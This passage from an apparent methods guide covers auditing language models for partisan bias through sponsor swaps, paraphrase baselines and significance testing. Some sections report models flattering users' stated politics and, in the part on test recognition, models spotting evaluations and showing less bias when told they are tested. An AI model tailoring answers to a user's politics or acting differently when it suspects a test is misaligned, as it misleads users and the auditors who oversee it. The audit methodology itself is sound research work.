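The paraphrases are a weak point. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording is guaranteed to preserve meaning, since even a small change in a medical record can affect how reliable the patient sounds. Bills are at least as sensitive to wording. A paraphrase that changed "may suspend" to "shall suspend" would remove the governor's discretion, and a model would be right to judge the two bills differently. Faulty paraphrases inflate the baseline and make real sponsor effects harder to detect. Someone who knows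 legislative language should read the paraphrases before the test, ideally without seeing the model's verdicts.

Long edits are also hard to match. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough to the target, and the rest changed too little. The colourful edits were this large, so their five significant results may be slightly exaggerated. A party label is short enough to avoid this problem, but a synonym for "introduced" is a different kind of change from a party's name. A placebo label, such as an invented party, would be a closer match.

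### What the measures record and miss

The flip rate does not count changes in approval probability that leave the model's usual verdict the same. If a model approves the governor bill with probability 0.95 under a Democrat and 0.85 under a Republican, it usually approves the bill in both cases, so the flip rate does not reflect the difference.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities directly. Let P be the model's probabilities of approving and rejecting a bill under one sponsor, Q the same probabilities under the other, and M the average of P and Q. Then

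JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model always approves under one sponsor and always rejects under the other.

A regression coefficient adds direction. It usually works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of approval. For each bill i, let Δ be the change in log-odds after the swap, and let d be +1 if the swap replaced a Republican with a Democrat and −1 if it did the reverse. The coefficient β in

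Δᵢ = βdᵢ + εᵢ

is the average gain from having a Democratic sponsor, and ε is whatever that average leaves unexplained.

The table applies these measures to three invented bills.

| Approval under Democrat, Republican | Does the verdict flip? | Gap in probability | JSD | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.85 | No | +0.10 | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | Yes | +0.10 | 0.007 | +0.40 |
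| 0.45, 0.55 | Yes | −0.10 | 0.007 | −0.40 |

The flip rate detects no change on the first bill, although that bill has the largest divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for the last two bills, so it can't show which sponsor did better. The signed gap and the regression coefficient do show this, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in their averages. An auditor therefore needs at least one measure of how much verdicts change and one of the direction of the change.

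These differences affect results on real data. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models short professional biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. That shift would lower a 50% probability to 38%, but the models were so sure of most answers that it rarely changed them. In the larger model, gender swaps flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate no longer differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.09), while the divergence and the coefficient still showed a clear effect.

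The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many bills are close calls. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found two models that voted No on 83–94% of Swiss referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If a model rejects 94% of bills under either sponsor, the flip rate can't exceed 12%, however strongly the sponsor's name affects the model's votes. An auditor should run a pilot and include enough bills that are close calls for the model.

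Closed models make this harder, because companies such as Anthropic don't provide the probabilities behind their models' answers. The auditor can estimate them by asking repeatedly, but if the model is evenly split on a bill, 20 runs leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Estimated divergence is also biased upward, because two batches of answers to the same prompt will usually differ a little by chance. For sampled answers, Yang and colleagues pooled each pair of batches, reshuffled the answers between them 10,000 times, and checked whether the original divergence was larger than the reshuffled ones.

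### A worked example with 200 bills

Suppose an auditor writes 200 bills in the same form as the governor vignette and records a model's majority verdict on each bill, first with a Democratic sponsor and then with a Republican one. The counts below are invented.

| | Approved under the Republican | Rejected under the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved under the Democrat** | 102 | 22 |
| **Rejected under the Democrat** | 6 | 70 |

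The verdict changes on 28 bills, so the flip rate is 14%. The model approves 124 bills (62%) with the Democratic sponsor and 108 (54%) with the Republican one, a signed gap of 8 percentage points.

To find the uncertainty, the auditor scores each bill +1 if the model approves it only under the Democrat, −1 if only under the Republican, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.08, and its standard error is

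√[(0.14 − 0.08²) / 200] ≈ 0.026.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 3 to 13 points. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and treated the verdicts as coming from two separate sets of 200 bills, the interval would have been about −2 to 18, and the result would have looked inconclusive.

The auditor also rewords each bill slightly without changing the sponsor. The verdict changes on 26 bills, or 13%, half towards approval and half towards rejection.

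Changing the sponsor's name flipped verdicts about as often as substituting a synonym, but 22 of the 28 flips it caused went in the same direction. The two flip rates differ by one percentage point, and the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 8 if the two kinds of flip are unrelated. If the party's name had acted like a random rewording, the 28 changes should have split about evenly. The exact McNemar test, described in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which compares models with their optimised versions, is suitable for checking this. It ignores every item on which the two verdicts agree and calculates how likely the split among the others would be if each were a coin toss. That paper tests only for deterioration, and so in one direction, but an auditor with no prediction should test both. Under the coin-toss assumption, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would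 occur about 4 times in 1,000.

The sponsor's name has a clear effect but hardly raises the number of flips, probably because both kinds of edit can change the model's judgment on the same borderline bills. Rewording flips some of these judgments in each direction. A preference for Democrats adds flips in the Democrat's favour and prevents some in the Republican's.

The interval above relies on a bell-curve approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such intervals understate the uncertainty in tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and this test has 200 bills. The exact McNemar test doesn't use the approximation and also finds a clear difference, so we can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but less confident about its range.

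A consistent direction does not by itself rule out a wording effect, because a paraphrase can also push the average verdict one way, perhaps by making the text more formal. Yang and colleagues reran Q-Pain, an older study of racial bias in pain treatment, on GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference in how likely the model was to deny treatment. But so did 18 of 28 comparisons between an original case and its paraphrase, including four of the five pairings in which the demographic difference had been significant. The evidence in the 200-bill example therefore depends on the even split among the paraphrases. Subtracting their net effect of zero leaves the gap at 8 points, but the interval widens to about 1 to 15 because both figures are uncertain.

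Another check is to name the party in several ways, such as "a Republican senator" and "Senator Hale (R)". If the gap appears with only one wording, the phrasing is a more likely cause than the party. Even a gap that remains after all these checks may come from what the model infers about the bill, which a paraphrase baseline cannot detect.

### Answer order and the words "yes" and "no"

The question, like the vignette, can distort a model's verdicts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculated how a model would score on the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, if it always chose the first option, "Strongly Disagree", whatever the statement said. It would score 4.36 towards the authoritarian end of the social scale and zero on the economic scale. The smallest model in the study got exactly these scores.

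These effects vary, so an auditor cannot measure them once and subtract them. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the two studies had nearly the same rate of order flips, but one showed a lean towards the second item and the other showed almost none. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a tendency to agree and instead found a tendency to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models tested are now several generations old.

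Huang shows that newer models still have such biases and separates their causes. When a model answers "yes" to a question about whether it supports a bill, its verdict, the word "yes" and the position of that word in the list of options all coincide. Asking the reverse question helps to separate them. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the bill when support means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when support means answering "no" to "Do you oppose this bill?" Then

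- stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- pull towards "yes": b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time when asked if it supports the governor bill and 60% when asked if it opposes the bill. Then p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.4. The stance is only +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the pull towards "yes" is +0.4. An auditor who asked only the first question would record strong support.

Across the 18 moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of −0.91 towards "no". Also varying the order of the options showed that −0.70 of this came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no overall pull (−0.08), so it would have passed a check that only reversed the question. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. An opposite pull towards the word "no"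 could have hidden this tendency in the yes/no format.

A bias that is the same under both sponsors largely cancels when the auditor subtracts one verdict from the other, but it can still distort the result. A strong bias towards "no" may turn close calls into firm rejections, leaving few bills for the sponsor's name to affect. Huang found that the form of the question mattered most where a model was nearly undecided, and hardly at all where its view was firm. Varying the format with the sponsor causes a serious error, for example if "support" comes first for Democratic bills and "oppose" first for Republican ones. The auditor should present each bill in every combination of sponsor, option order and question direction, then average over the last two.

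However, balancing the order doesn't make a model's answers coherent. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models to place themselves between two reasonable positions on issues such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The models rarely declared themselves neutral, but their answers were often incoherent, and an average of incoherent answers may look like a moderate view.

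Free text avoids the answer options. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used a second model as a judge to record which side each had taken. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers. In a sponsor-swap test, the auditor should remove the sponsor's name from the answer before the judge reads it, in case the name affects the judge too. The auditor should also fix the rule for reading answers in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the software filter that extracted answers from a model's text on a maths test, and the model's score rose from 23% to 57%.

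### Running many tests

The 200-bill result is convincing if it was the only test. An auditor who examines ten models on eight policy topics tests 80 gaps, and at the usual 5% threshold about four will look significant even if no model responds to party. In that case, reporting only those four would persuade readers of an effect that doesn't exist.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The gap in the example has a p-value of 0.0037, so it would remain significant as one of 13 tests (0.05/13 = 0.0038) but not as one of 14. The Holm procedure is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

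Lin recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons before collecting data and applying Holm's procedure to them. For a limited set of secondary comparisons, an auditor can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The auditor should report more open-ended comparisons with intervals and without claiming significance. The auditor should also disclose any prompts they tried and dropped, since trying several wordings and keeping the one with the largest gap is another way of running many tests.

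### What a claim of consistency requires

To report that a model treats both parties alike, an auditor can declare a margin beforehand and show that the gap is smaller than it, as Singh describes. The standard method, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. Failing to find a significant gap isn't enough, because a test with ten bills would miss almost any gap.

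If the true gap is zero, the number of bills needed for an 80% chance of success is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f / m²,

where f is the flip rate and m is the margin, both written as proportions. For a flip rate of 14%, this gives the following approximate requirements:

| Margin | Bills needed |
|---|---|
| ±1 percentage point | 12,000 |
| ±2 points | 3,000 |
| ±3 points | 1,330 |
| ±5 points | 480 |

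Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which requires fewer items but gives only a 60% chance of success when the true gap is zero, because the interval can cross the margin on either side. Even the larger numbers are minimums. If the true gap is 1 point and the margin is 2, the auditor needs about 8,700 bills, nearly three times as many as the table lists for that margin. A set of 200 bills with a 14% flip rate and a gap of exactly zero would have a 90% interval of about ±4.4 points, too wide to support a claim of consistency within 2 points.

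The margin has to come from the model's intended use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin its data can support but does not call the result equivalence. A margin calculated this way only rules out larger effects, and if it exceeds any difference a user could reasonably ignore, the test is inconclusive. In Singh's audit of published claims that compressed models match their originals, none of the 16 eligible claims had a numerical margin declared in advance.

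A gap can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points for the difference between the languages. Four models showed detectable differences, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all four met the standard for equivalence. The 8-point sponsor gap would not meet the same standard because its 90% interval extends to about 12 points.

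A small signed gap supports only a claim about averages. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different items right. To claim consistency on individual bills, an auditor needs to set a second margin in advance for how far the sponsor flip rate may exceed the paraphrase baseline.

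## The asker's identity and signs that it is a test

Even a sponsor gap that clearly exceeds the paraphrase baseline may come from the model's guess about who is asking or what the question is for.

Survey researchers recognize two forms of this problem. Interviewer effects arise when respondents' answers depend on who is asking. For example, people may answer questions about race differently depending on the interviewer's race. Demand effects arise when respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to produce that result. Cover stories, such as Cohen's presentation of his experiment as a memory study, make the purpose harder to guess.

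### Whether survey respondents try to please the researcher

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects by telling some respondents about the hypothesis. They replicated five published designs with more than 12,000 online respondents, including one in which partisans chose between news stories from sources such as Fox News and MSNBC, and the experiment by Tomz and Weeks on attacking democracies. Before the experiment, some respondents read a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it, and others read nothing extra. In two of the designs, some respondents read that the researchers expected the opposite of the usual effect.

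If respondents want to help, the effect should grow once they know the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson therefore estimated a difference in differences,

[Y(treated, told) − Y(control, told)] − [Y(treated, not told) − Y(control, not told)],

where Y is the average response. They found no sign that knowing the hypothesis made people confirm it. A 25-cent bonus for supporting the hypothesis did increase the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, many of whom take surveys regularly. The same bonus had no detectable effect in samples from a commercial survey company. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also conclude from recent evidence that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

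Another explanation is that respondents weren't paying attention. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, relays this objection, and Mummolo and Peterson's data give it some support. Without any help, 33% of respondents picked the correct hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first two surveys, a hint or a full statement of the hypothesis raised that share by only 5 to 22 percentage points.

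A language model processes every word of the prompt, so inattention gives no such protection. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The reassuring results from people are therefore a poor guide to models.

### Six models and a change of asker

Törnberg and Schimmel measured the asker's effect on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30,990 responses to three questionnaires: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Pew had published how Democrats and Republicans answered the panel questions, so Törnberg and Schimmel could calculate which party's answers each model's answers were closer to.

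All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when they had no information about the asker. They then gave new answers to the 500 panel questions that most divided the parties, this time with a sentence about the asker before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Asker | Share of the 500 questions answered more like Democrats (range across models) |
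|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of "not stated" for each model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was conservative, five of the six models also moved from the left half of the Political Compass scale to the right half. GPT-4o stayed in the left half, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on the scale, which runs from −2 to +2. The shifts were smaller but followed the same lopsided pattern when the asker was from the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress.

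Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. This ratio compares changes in the distance between a model's answers and a party's, and it is fragile because the leftward change was only 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they averaged four runs, the progressive asker brought the models no closer to Democrats by this measure, which leaves the ratio undefined. The shares in the table give a ratio nearer three to one, with shifts of 10–17 points for the progressive asker and 28–62 for the conservative. The asymmetry appears in every model, but its size depends heavily on the measure.

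### Whether the default answers show a real leaning

Törnberg and Schimmel favour a ceiling effect as the explanation. If a model already gives the answers a left-leaning asker would want, it has little room to move further left when told that the asker is a progressive. They point out that models that started further left tended to move further right for the conservative (r = 0.80) and less far left for the progressive (r = −0.79). They argue that a model with firm left-wing commitments should instead have moved less for the conservative.

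But the first correlation would appear under almost any account in which the models end up at similar positions when the asker is conservative, whether they are flattering the asker, playing a conservative character or following what they take to be an instruction. A model that goes from −1.2 to +0.5 moves 1.7 points, while one that goes from −0.6 to +0.5 moves 1.1. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 also just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.056).

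The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" looks rather like an instruction to answer as a conservative. The best evidence against that reading is the Heritage Foundation condition, in which the asker states only where they work and the models' answers still moved to the right.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models, on 30 of the most partisan questions, which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt said nothing about the asker, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. The Democratic share rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default prompt already implies an asker who expects a left-leaning answer.

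A model that simply treats the Democratic answer as correct might well reply the same way, since people who ask questions usually want correct answers. Another of their probes fits this reading better. Of the models' 353 descriptions of the default asker, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. But the models placed this person at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

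Three askers with no stated politics provide a more direct test: an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework and a retiree with a survey from the mail. If the default leaning came mostly from a guess that a liberal academic was asking, the retiree should have reduced it considerably. On the same 30 questions, the retiree and the ordinary American each moved the answers about 0.03 away from those of Democrats and the student hardly moved them, while the conservative Republican moved them by 0.47.

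Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under default prompts is real. They add that the Political Compass Test contains 36 right-leaning statements and only 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that merely tended to agree would have scored on the right. Their experiment is convincing evidence that a stated party changes the answers, but much weaker evidence that guesses about the auditor produce the lean when no party is stated.

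A technique from experimental economics does not settle the question either. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) deliberately induce demand effects and use the results to bound how people would behave without them. Applying this method here would place each model's own share of Democratic answers between its shares for the conservative and progressive askers. Across models, the highest share for the conservative asker is 43% and the lowest for the progressive asker is 85%, so every model's bounds include both an even split and a strong left lean. Weaker cues would narrow the bounds, but the bounds would be valid only if those cues were at least as strong as any in the default prompt.

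### Political cues in wording and personal details

Users can reveal their politics without naming a party. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term "ideological mimicry" for a model's tendency to shift towards the political position that a user's words or personal details suggest. They tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants".

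Changing the terms made the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, switch sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. Switches were more common in multiple-choice answers than in free text, at 24.0% against 9.8% for the open-weight models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

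As Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, the paired terms are not strict synonyms. Calling migrants "illegal" makes a claim about them, so a model may be reacting to that claim rather than to a guess about the user. Their biography experiment avoids this problem by keeping the question fixed and adding a description of the user. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of these prompts and failed to answer more often when the user was conservative, so an auditor who varies the asker should count refusals separately for each asker.

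These results also complicate the ceiling explanation. Loaded terms and premises on the side that liberal users favoured moved answers by 0.74 points compared with neutral questions from national election surveys, while those on the other side moved them by 0.23. If the models were already close to a left-hand limit, wording on the liberal side should have moved them less. The two studies used different questions and had no models in common, but the asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found is evidently not a general rule.

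A user's identity and opinion can also have quite different effects on the same model. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on short news items about policy. The prompt included the user's identity, the user's opinion, both or neither. The identity was a description of one of nine political groups defined by Pew, such as Committed Conservatives. The opinion was a first-person argument for one side, with no personal details. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

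The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76:

| Model | Gap between right- and left-leaning identities | Gap between right- and left-leaning opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinions users expressed. When a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, the model moved 6.9 points to the right. In general, an identity and an opinion together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

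The prompts stated that the model was writing for a user with the background described. This invites tailoring, so the identity effects may be larger than in ordinary conversation. The judges' scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (r = 0.63 on 100 comments). The pattern still matters for sponsor-swap tests because a party's name is much more like an identity than an argument. A model could pass a sycophancy test that uses stated opinions and still adjust its verdicts to suit the party it attributes to the user.

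The evidence is less clear on whether the asker's identity also affects the plain facts a model gives. *Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, once for each of 100 invented users of different ages, occupations and backgrounds. The researchers converted the answers into numerical vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 across models. Among topics, it was lowest for the job market (0.79) and highest for the leaders of the G7 countries (0.90).

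Banyas and colleagues did not measure how much the answers vary when the same user asks twice. Their benchmark for consistency is the average across models, 0.8656, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the variation is due to the user and how much is ordinary randomness. Some tailoring may be helpful, since a nurse and a retired miner could reasonably want different facts about the job market.

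### Crossing three askers with three sponsors

The governor vignette doesn't identify the asker, so a model may use the sponsor's party as evidence of the asker's. Suppose a model rates the bill 3 for a Democratic asker and 5 for a Republican one, and the sponsor's party has no other effect on the rating. Suppose also that the model assigns a 30% probability to the asker being a Republican if the sponsor is a Democrat, and 60% if the sponsor is a Republican. Weighted by these probabilities, the ratings will be 3.6 for the Democratic sponsor and 4.2 for the Republican one, and the auditor will record a preference for Republican sponsors that the model doesn't have.

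To separate the two effects, the auditor can present each bill in nine versions, combining three askers with three sponsors. The asker says "I'm a Democrat", "I'm a Republican" or something that doesn't indicate a party, such as "I live in this state". The sponsor is a Democrat, a Republican or not mentioned. The asker's short statements are safer than "As a Republican, I want your view", which a model could interpret as a request to adopt a persona.

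The next table gives invented ratings for three models. Each cell lists the rating with a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor and no sponsor.

| Asker | Model 1: sponsor is only a hint | Model 2: favours the asker's party | Model 3: favours Democratic sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 4 |
| Republican | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 4 | 5, 3, 4 |
| No party stated | 3.6, 4.2, 3.9 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 3, 4 |

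Write V(a, s) for the verdict with asker a and sponsor s, using D for Democrat, R for Republican and 0 for no party. Four comparisons tell the models apart:

| Effect | Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker | V(D, 0) − V(R, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsor, once the asker's party is known | Average of V(D, D) − V(D, R) and V(R, D) − V(R, R) | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Favouring the asker's party | [V(D, D) − V(D, R)] − [V(R, D) − V(R, R)] | 0 | +4 | 0 |
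| Sponsor as a hint about the asker | V(0, D) − V(0, R), minus the sponsor effect above | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary sponsor-swap test uses only the bottom row of the ratings. It would detect a small preference for Republicans in Model 1 and none in Model 2, even though Model 2 gives each party's supporters a higher rating for their own side's bill.

The comparison for hints works only if the model's ratings do not favour the asker's party. Suppose Model 2 assigned a 75% probability that an asker who states no party is a Democrat, whoever sponsors the bill. It would then rate the Democratic version 4.5 and the Republican version 3.5 for those askers. The comparison would give +1 even though the sponsor's party had not changed the model's estimate of the asker's party. If the third effect in the table is large, the auditor should report the sponsor gap for each asker separately and not estimate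 the effect of the hint.

The design also requires more bills, because measuring how much a model favours the asker's party means subtracting one sponsor gap from another. If the errors in the two gaps are independent, the difference takes about twice as many bills to estimate as precisely as a single gap.

### How often models recognise a test

A model may also infer that the prompt is an evaluation rather than a sincere request for its opinion. An invented bill followed by a seven-point scale doesn't resemble most conversations with a chatbot. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, 91% of the models' descriptions of the asker cited the multiple-choice format.

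In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The evaluations included tests for discrimination and questionnaires about opinions. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark Li and colleagues built on, had found scores of up to 0.83 among nine models, though on different transcripts.

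These figures are best treated as an upper limit, because a model that can identify an evaluation when asked may not consider the question otherwise. But a model's silence doesn't show that it took the prompt for a real request. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that a simple measure of internal activity distinguished evaluation prompts from real ones clearly better than chance in all six open-weight models studied. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal measure may partly reflect differences in topic and style between test questions and real chats, so it doesn't prove that the models recognised the prompts as tests.

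Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour considerably. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, added a note to one task saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. The study argues that the models can't have been treating the original prompts as tests, because the note would then have changed nothing. This rules out that the models had fully recognised the test, but they may have suspected one, and the note could have made them certain.

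Telling Mummolo and Peterson's respondents the purpose of an experiment did not change its effects, but telling models that they were being evaluated reduced their bias. Researchers usually worry that demand effects in people will inflate a result, but with models the greater risk is that an audit will underestimate bias.

An auditor can apply Mummolo and Peterson's difference in differences by running the sponsor swap with and without such a note. If the gap falls from 0.8 points to 0.2 when the note is present, the model behaves differently in a test that it recognises, and the run without the note may also understate the gap.

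Making the prompt resemble real use also helps. The auditor could ask for a briefing memo with a recommendation, as a legislative aide might, and score the memo afterwards. Mentioning scoring in the prompt is risky. Li and colleagues describe a business task whose instructions said someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of an evaluation, but GPT-5.4 did not.

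### Both versions in one conversation

Putting both versions of a sponsor-swap test in the same conversation makes its purpose obvious, because the model sees two bills that are identical except for the word "Democratic" or "Republican". The model can also repeat its first rating, which is still in the conversation.

Survey researchers disagree about how much this matters in people. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) recommended showing the same respondents more than one version whenever possible, because they found little sign that doing so distorted the results. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this advice rests on just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. A model can reread the first version and the number it gave, while people may forget the exact wording or the number.

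If a model repeats its first rating when it sees the second version, a large sponsor effect can go unnoticed. Suppose a model, in separate conversations, rates the Democratic version of the governor bill 5 and the Republican version 3. In a shared conversation, it gives both versions 5 if the Democratic one comes first and 3 if the Republican one does. Each conversation looks consistent, but the party that comes first still moves both ratings by two points. An auditor who always put the Democrat first would miss this. The auditor should therefore randomise the order and analyse the first ratings separately. If the prompt doesn't announce a second version, those first ratings are equivalent to ratings from separate conversations.

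The second ratings measure whether the model treats the sponsor's party as irrelevant when the comparison is obvious. If it still rates the bills differently, an unnoticed influence of the name is not the whole explanation, and the auditor can ask the model for its reasons. These ratings help predict how the model will respond when a user compares similar bills from both parties in one chat, but they are a poor guide to what it will tell an aide who pastes in a single bill.

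## Demographic swaps in tests of language models

Much of the method for swapping identities in prompts comes from research on race and gender discrimination, which has produced a formal definition of fairness and a well-developed set of test scenarios. Critics have since found serious problems with such tests.

### Changing a word and changing a person

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the person's group, X the other observed facts about them, U the unobserved background factors and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

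P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means setting the person's group, A, and letting everything that depends on it change too. This takes three steps: infer U from what is known about the person, change A, and recalculate the variables that depend on it.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. As an illustration with invented numbers, a driver's preference for red could be X = U + 0.5A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. A member with a preference of 0.8 then has an aggressiveness of 0.3. If the same driver were not in the group, their aggressiveness would still be 0.3, but their preference for red would fall to 0.3.

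The insurer could base its risk score on X and ignore race, or use X − 0.5A, which recovers the driver's aggressiveness.

| Risk score | Original driver | Only the word for race changes | Race changes in the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| X − 0.5A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Replacing the word on the application form gives the wrong result for both formulas. The first formula passes this test even though it overcharges the group, and the second fails it even though it treats the driver fairly.

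A test that edits a prompt can only swap words. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave this narrower standard its own name, counterfactual token fairness. A classifier f meets it if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every version x′ that substitutes one identity term for another, where ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. A toxicity classifier in their study failed badly. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

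The narrower standard is better for political sponsors. A sponsor's party influences a bill's contents, so a minimum-wage bill introduced by a Democrat would probably have been different if a Republican had introduced it. Under the full causal definition, an evaluator that judged the two bills on their contents could count as unfair to one of the parties. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some of an attribute's effects, but an auditor would still have to decide which ones. A sponsor-swap test avoids this problem by keeping the bill's text fixed.

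Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made such comparisons part of CheckList, a general method for testing language software. In one of their user studies, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's invariance tests as making an edit that should leave the model's prediction unchanged. Its directional expectation tests make an edit that should change the prediction in a particular way. Most identity swaps are invariance tests, so their results are valid only if the answer shouldn't change.

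### DiscrimEval and Claude 2.0

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied the idea to decisions people might ask a language model to make. The researchers, at Anthropic, had a model propose 96 topics and write a question about each, with blanks for a person's age, race and gender. They removed badly constructed questions and those with no clearly good outcome for the person. The remaining 70 questions, known as DiscrimEval, include whether to approve a loan, grant parole, advance legislation or go on a date. "Yes" is always the better answer for the person. Human raters gave a sample of the questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

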